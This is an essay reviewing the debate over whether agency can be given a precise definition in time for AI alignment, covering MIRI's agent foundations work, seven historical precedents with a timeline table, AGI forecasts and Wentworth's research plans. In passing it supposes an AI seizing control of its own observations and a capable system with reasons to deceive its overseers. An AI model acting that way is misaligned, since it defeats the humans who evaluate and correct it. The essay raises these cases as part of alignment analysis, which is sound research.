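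Some other sceptics doubt that a precise theory exists. According to Rice and Manheim, Rohin Shah expects that MIRI's theories will never be precise enough to support further layers of theory, as physics is, and Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Daniel Dewey doubted that a precise theory would help, so producing one would not answer him. He pointed out in 2017 that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems, and thought that similar descriptions might demand too much computation.

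### Confused or merely complicated

*We are confused about agency* takes its title from a phrase common among researchers in MIRI's tradition and argues, with about 65 per cent confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word. Being confused here means lacking even the right concepts, but statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all written about agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. The author thinks agency resembles life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and the laws of thermodynamics limit them all, but they use many different mechanisms. Biologists can find this intricate without being confused about what life is.

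The concepts these fields share are weak evidence of convergence. The fields have borrowed from one another, so Kreisel's worry about a common error applies. More recent definitions of agency differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

One commenter objected that the post had misread the phrase "we are confused." The commenter said people use it to mean that the current theory, expected utility maximization, has anomalies that point to a better one, not that there is no theory. The commenter compared this to physicists before Einstein saying that they were confused about space and time. It would have been a mistake to object that many successful equations already used both concepts. The author replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that there is no reason to expect an equally clean theory of *bounded* agents, those with limited time and computing power. Different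 theories might suit different aspects of them.

Another commenter answered that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are removed, as relativity turns into Newton's mechanics at low speeds. This is a sensible requirement, but as the author pointed out, it only constrains what such a theory must be like if there is one.

Computation supports the author's view. Every function that a Turing machine can compute is computable within some time limit, so the theory with limits does lead back to the theory without them. But Turing's concept is simple because it ignores those limits. When theorists put them back, the simplicity was lost, and people still dispute what counts as *feasible* computation. The same could easily happen with agency, which matters because every agent that alignment researchers worry about is bounded.

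A commenter named Tsvi made the best reply to the comparison with life. Biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature and some shared concepts. Someone who had just learned Linnaeus's classification of species might have announced that biology was no longer confused, because she could not imagine what was missing. Tsvi thinks even biologists in 1900 lacked fundamental concepts, such as the networks by which genes regulate one another. The author answered that today's understanding of agency is probably more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted not knowing the history well enough to be sure.

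Tsvi is right that a subject can be complicated and also lack its central idea. But the comparison with life gives little encouragement to those who want a definition of agency, since biologists made their progress without defining life. If agency follows that pattern, researchers may come to understand very well how agents arise and work without ever having a formula that identifies them.

The two sides also disagree less than the slogan suggests. The post accepts that researchers lack the concepts they need for alignment, but prefers the wording "we are confused about AI alignment". Another reader illustrates the missing clarity with the example of a nuclear engineer, who knows in advance how much energy and radiation a plant will produce and how it might fail. Nobody in the discussion claims to know as much about an AI agent. They disagree about where to start. The post favors working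 directly on questions such as trust and correction, while Tsvi doubts that anyone can settle these without a general account of minds, because a system that modifies itself may discard whatever its designers relied on.

### Whether agency has a working practice

People had long used calculus and probability to get answers they trusted before anyone made either precise. Agency also has some established uses. People predict one another every day from their beliefs and wishes, economists model firms as maximizers, and engineers train programs to win games. But these uses rarely give exact answers that a definition must reproduce.

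*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that the history of science counts against building theory from so little evidence, because theory seems to need a huge base of it and constant exchange with practice. It proposes deliberately producing small examples of feared behaviour, such as deception, in current models and studying them safely until a more general theory emerges.

Altair disagrees. He finds it hard to think of an experiment that would bear on his work, because he does not think researchers are held back by a lack of information. Dangerous agents don't exist yet, and he thinks that decades of living among people have taught him enough about agents. His precedent is computability. He thinks Archimedes could not have worked it out, because nothing in Archimedes' life pointed to the idea of a computing machine, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without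 knowing anything about transistors. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

The replies under *Agent foundations* mostly concern whether computability is a fair comparison. An anonymous critic suspects that computation was uniquely easy to formalize among intuitive concepts, and that people remember the mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. A reader, aysja, answers that the same bias affects experiments, most of which are also forgotten, and that thinking from first principles produced Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. This is a good defence of trying to define agency, but it doesn't help to estimate the odds of success.

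Mateusz Bagiński suggests that agency may belong with complex systems instead, where researchers often have to observe before they can explain. His example is Kleiber's law, by which an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found the pattern in measurements, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that carry supplies through the body, which no one would have thought to do without the measurements.

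The dispute continued in 2026, when *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* compared some of the field's work to that of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote equations about desire that predicted nothing. It also warned against formalizing an inherently imprecise concept. A defender of the field replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. Another reader thought current systems still offer clues to the kind of superintelligence people will build, but the defender objected that AI systems may themselves invent quite different designs.

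A reader who had given a talk on the field in Tokyo made the most practical complaint. Researchers have spent years on mathematics that supposedly applies to any agent, and since 2022 they have had machines that can at least simulate agency, but hardly anyone has asked whether Gemini updates its beliefs as the theories describe or whether a language model uses logical induction. The reader's point was that applying the tools to these systems would show either that they work or why they don't.

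In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts, Fernand0 rejects the compromise that the field merely needs more contact with evidence. One of the posts, *Bunk in AF*, argues that the only two coherent positions are that a non-empirical theory of agency is possible, and that there is no such field and people should do empirical work under another name. Supporters and opponents may agree that some of the work is worthless, and even that evidence would improve it, but opponents think the whole subject is empty, while supporters think some failed attempts are almost inevitable at such an early stage.

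This argument is persuasive about a finished theory, since nobody tests a theorem about Turing machines by experiment. It is less persuasive about how people arrive at the definition, which is the stage that research on agency has reached. Turing ran no experiments, but he analysed an activity in which an observer could see every step on paper. Kelvin's definition of temperature came after two centuries of work with thermometers. The steps by which a person or a dog pursues a goal are mostly hidden, so we may learn less from everyday experience of agents than from experience of clerks. The inner workings of trained networks are easier to examine, which is a reason to study them even for someone who wants a purely mathematical theory.

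Altair's position is also milder than it first sounds. He told his critics that he means to produce a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, though after a little over three years he has none yet. Another reader, Cole Wyeth, has made a prediction based on the theory of ideal learning that grew out of Solomonoff's work. He predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without special training, at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs, and they apparently are. But Wyeth calls the prediction's connection to the theory very loose, and it concerns how a system learns rather than its goals.

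## How long the successes took, and how long alignment may have

Even if agency resembles the concepts that people have made precise, alignment researchers would still need the definition before developers build the systems it is meant for. This is the fifth premise of the argument from precedent. The past successes give some idea of how long such work takes, but the estimate depends heavily on when one starts counting.

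### Two start dates

We can count the time it took to define a concept from an early use of the concept or from the first clear need for a definition, which may come centuries later. For agency, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice (1944) can serve as the early use. The need became explicit in MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to formalize the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on, and how to score its performance there. They thought Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence was the right type of answer, but it scores an agent by what the agent observes, so an agent that seized control of its own observations would do very well.

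Here are the dates for the seven successes and for agency.

| Concept | Early use | First clear need | Precise version | Years from early use | Years from need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | about 300 BC, Euclid | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann | 1936, Turing | about 2,200 | 8 |
| Information | 1924, Nyquist | 1928, Hartley | 1948, Shannon | 24 | 20 |
| Probability | 1654, Pascal and Fermat | 1900, Hilbert | 1933, Kolmogorov | 279 | 33 |
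| Limits | 1684, Leibniz | 1784, Berlin prize | 1821, Cauchy | 137 | 37 |
| Randomness | 1889, Bertrand | 1919, von Mises | 1966, Martin-Löf | 77 | 47 |
| Causation | 1739, Hume | 1921, Wright | 1995, Pearl | 256 | 74 |
| Temperature | about 1600, thermoscopes | 1693, Halley | 1848, Thomson | about 250 | 155 |
| *Median of the seven* | | | | *about 250* | *37* |
| Agency | 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern | 2014, MIRI | none accepted | 82 so far | 12 so far |

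Many of these dates are debatable. Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a method, not a definition, and Halley only wanted thermometer makers to share a scale. Hume could count as the first person to need a definition of causation, which would make both of its figures 256. Aristotle wrote about acting for an end, so the early use of agency could be dated more than two thousand years earlier.

The median is 37 years or about 250, depending on the choice of start date. If agency took the median time, researchers would have a definition in 2051, counting 37 years from MIRI's agenda, or in about 2194, counting 250 years from von Neumann and Morgenstern. If the need for a definition of limits began with Berkeley's attack in 1734 instead of the Berlin prize, the shorter median rises to 47 years.

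### Why the medians are not a forecast

Seven cases would be too few to estimate the median duration closely even if someone had drawn them at random. Each duration would then have an even chance of being longer than the true median, and the chance that at least two of the seven fall on each side of it would be 112 in 128, or 87.5 per cent. So one could be 87.5 per cent confident that the true median lies between the second-shortest duration, 20 years, and the second-longest, 74 years. Counted from 2014, that range runs from 2034 to 2088.

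The seven successes were chosen because they succeeded, not at random, and the list omits unfinished attempts because they have no duration to record. If one adds the six stalled attempts and treats them as never finishing, the median of the thirteen is 155 years, the longest time any of the successes took. With two more failures, most of the attempts would never finish, so the median would be "never".

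Calendar years are also a poor measure of work. MIRI had three researchers in 2015, so less work has been done in the twelve years since its agenda than one might assume. More people work on the subject now, and they have better tools. On the other hand, none of the seven concepts had a deadline. Mathematicians could wait for Cauchy because calculus already gave right answers, and physicists used thermometers for two centuries without Kelvin's definition. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application has often come before theory, but argued that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. There is little historical evidence of how often people manage that.

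### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about when developers will build AI systems capable enough to need the theory. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so the 2030 date is an assumption, though presumably one it finds plausible.

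In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across many fields, would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years, or 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, or about 2038, partly because one researcher expected to wait 52 years. At the end of 2024 Wentworth thought that AI capable of improving itself without help was two or three years away if the new models trained to reason step by step would lead to it, and about ten if not. He leaned towards ten.

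The AI Futures Project's scenario has superintelligence arriving two years before the median date for general intelligence in MIRI's poll, even though superintelligence is more demanding. All these dates come from people who already think the problem is urgent, so they may be biased toward early arrival.

Agency has already taken longer than computability did after 1928. The other six successes each took more than 18 years, counted from the first clear need. Counted from MIRI's agenda, agency would have 16 years by 2030, 18 by 2032 and 24 by 2038. A delay to 2040 would allow 26 years, which is enough for information but for none of the other five. So unless the researcher who expected to wait until about 2075 is right, researchers on agency would have to be faster than most of their predecessors.

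People also need time to put a definition to use. Kolmogorov's conditional probability took about twenty years to come into use, and so did Pearl's graphs in health research. Even if a definition of agency needed only five years to reach the people who build AI systems, it would have had to exist by 2025 to help with systems that arrive in 2030.

### Wentworth's estimates

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth recalled that a year earlier he had given his alignment plan better than even odds of working before AI killed everyone, and had expected general AI in ten to fifteen years. The plan begins with clearing up confusions about agency. He had privately guessed that the plan would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. After one year he thought he was on schedule. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower,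 which he noted can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality. He and another researcher had tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, and basically failed, though a test on a network that generates images worked quite well.

Wentworth uses "abstractions" to mean summaries of a system that leave out most of its detail. Some of them seem to be useful to any observer. When molecules bounce around in a box, every collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their motion. Soon only a few facts, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, still help to predict anything, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same summary. He calls such summaries natural latents and has worked out general conditions for them. One is that the information must be recoverable from many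 different parts of the system, as the energy is.

According to Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and nobody knows what the next one will look like. The theory specifies which information a good summary contains, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws relate its parts. He understands even less about how a trained network represents such summaries internally, which someone looking for a goal inside one would need to know. By the time of the update, the three years he had allowed for the core concepts were over, and abstraction is only one component of agency he wants to define. By the end of 2024 he had put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent.

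His experience shows how unreliable such estimates are, even when someone expects to be too optimistic and adds a margin. It does not show that the concepts are out of reach. If they take him ten years instead of three, that will still be faster than most of the seven successes.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI was likely to be decades away, and accepted the risk that work begun so early might prove irrelevant. By 2018, Soares thought haste was essential, but still considered it very possible to resolve enough confusion about alignment before someone built general AI. MIRI had by then also started research that used software to test its ideas, partly so that good engineers could contribute alongside the unusual kind of mathematician who could do its earlier work.

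MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Shortly afterwards MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that it would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Its members planned to continue as independent researchers.

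This was a judgement about the fifth premise, since Soares and Yudkowsky did not claim that agency cannot be defined. In the discussion below the announcement, a staff member said the team's existence was a net good, although the leadership had too little hope in the work to keep paying for it.

One reader there asked why an organization that wants a halt would stop sponsoring research that people could use during it. This is a good question, because a long halt is the one policy that would remove the deadline. The usual defence is that MIRI has limited money, and without a halt the research would come too late anyway. But if a halt lasted only ten years, as the delay in *AI 2040* does, it would matter how far theorists had got before it began.

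### Whether AI can shorten the work

Another reader wanted theorists of agency to be ready for a time when AI systems can do much of the research. AI systems are already good at finding proofs. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Some AI systems write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

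Faster proofs would have shortened some of these histories. Eleven years passed before anyone proved Pearl's rules complete, and seven before Schnorr linked Martin-Löf's tests to incompressible strings. AI could also help people discard bad definitions sooner. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth went unrefuted for about a decade, although the proof against it is only a few lines long. A program that searched for such proofs might have found it within days.

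But Lean can check only whether a conclusion follows from a definition, not whether the definition captures what people meant. If a machine had proved at once in 1935 that Church's two definitions of calculability were equivalent, Gödel would probably have been no more convinced, because he was waiting for an analysis of what calculation involves. Nobody seems to have published good evidence that AI systems can supply such an analysis for a concept that people have not yet made precise. Testing them on old cases is difficult because their training data includes accounts of Turing's and Shannon's work. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts written before 1936.

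If AI systems can propose thousands of definitions, people will have to choose among them. Machines might help by quickly working out what theorems each definition yields, which is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness for a logical concept. They would help less with similarity, since people have to say what they wanted the concept for. Wentworth expects the main limit on AI assistance to be people's ability to tell "slop from actual progress", and so plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

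In a related point, Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2014 that it was risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. With a good theory of ideal reasoning under uncertainty, someone could ask a machine for better and better approximations to it, but someone without probability theory could ask only for good ways to revise confidence in a claim, and would have trouble judging the answer. Researchers who asked an AI system for a definition of agency today would be in much the same position as the person without probability theory.

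### Whether part of a definition is enough

A defender of the fifth premise can reply that researchers don't need the whole theory in time. Soares and Fallenstein themselves wrote that people need to solve only the parts required to build one minimal, reliable system. They wrote that this system could then help with the rest, if people had good reason to trust its research.

Concepts have sometimes been useful long before they were finished. De Moivre's rules served gamblers and insurers for two centuries before Kolmogorov's axioms, and Regnault's air thermometers were useful before Kelvin defined absolute temperature. But little came of Hartley's formula for information in the twenty years before Shannon, because it could not handle the cases that people cared about, as De Moivre's rules and Regnault's thermometers could.

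Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But people can't safely delegate any problem to a capable system that has reasons to deceive them, including the problem of removing those reasons. So before they can rely on AI for the rest of a theory of agency, they need the part that tells them whether a system is working against them. That part is close to what Wentworth wanted from a full definition.

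It could still be easier than defining agency in general. Researchers would need to recognize only one kind of goal in one kind of machine, and could leave open whether thermostats, bacteria and companies are agents. Turing also chose a narrow target, a clerk computing with pencil and paper, and his was the quickest of the seven successes, though one case is weak evidence.
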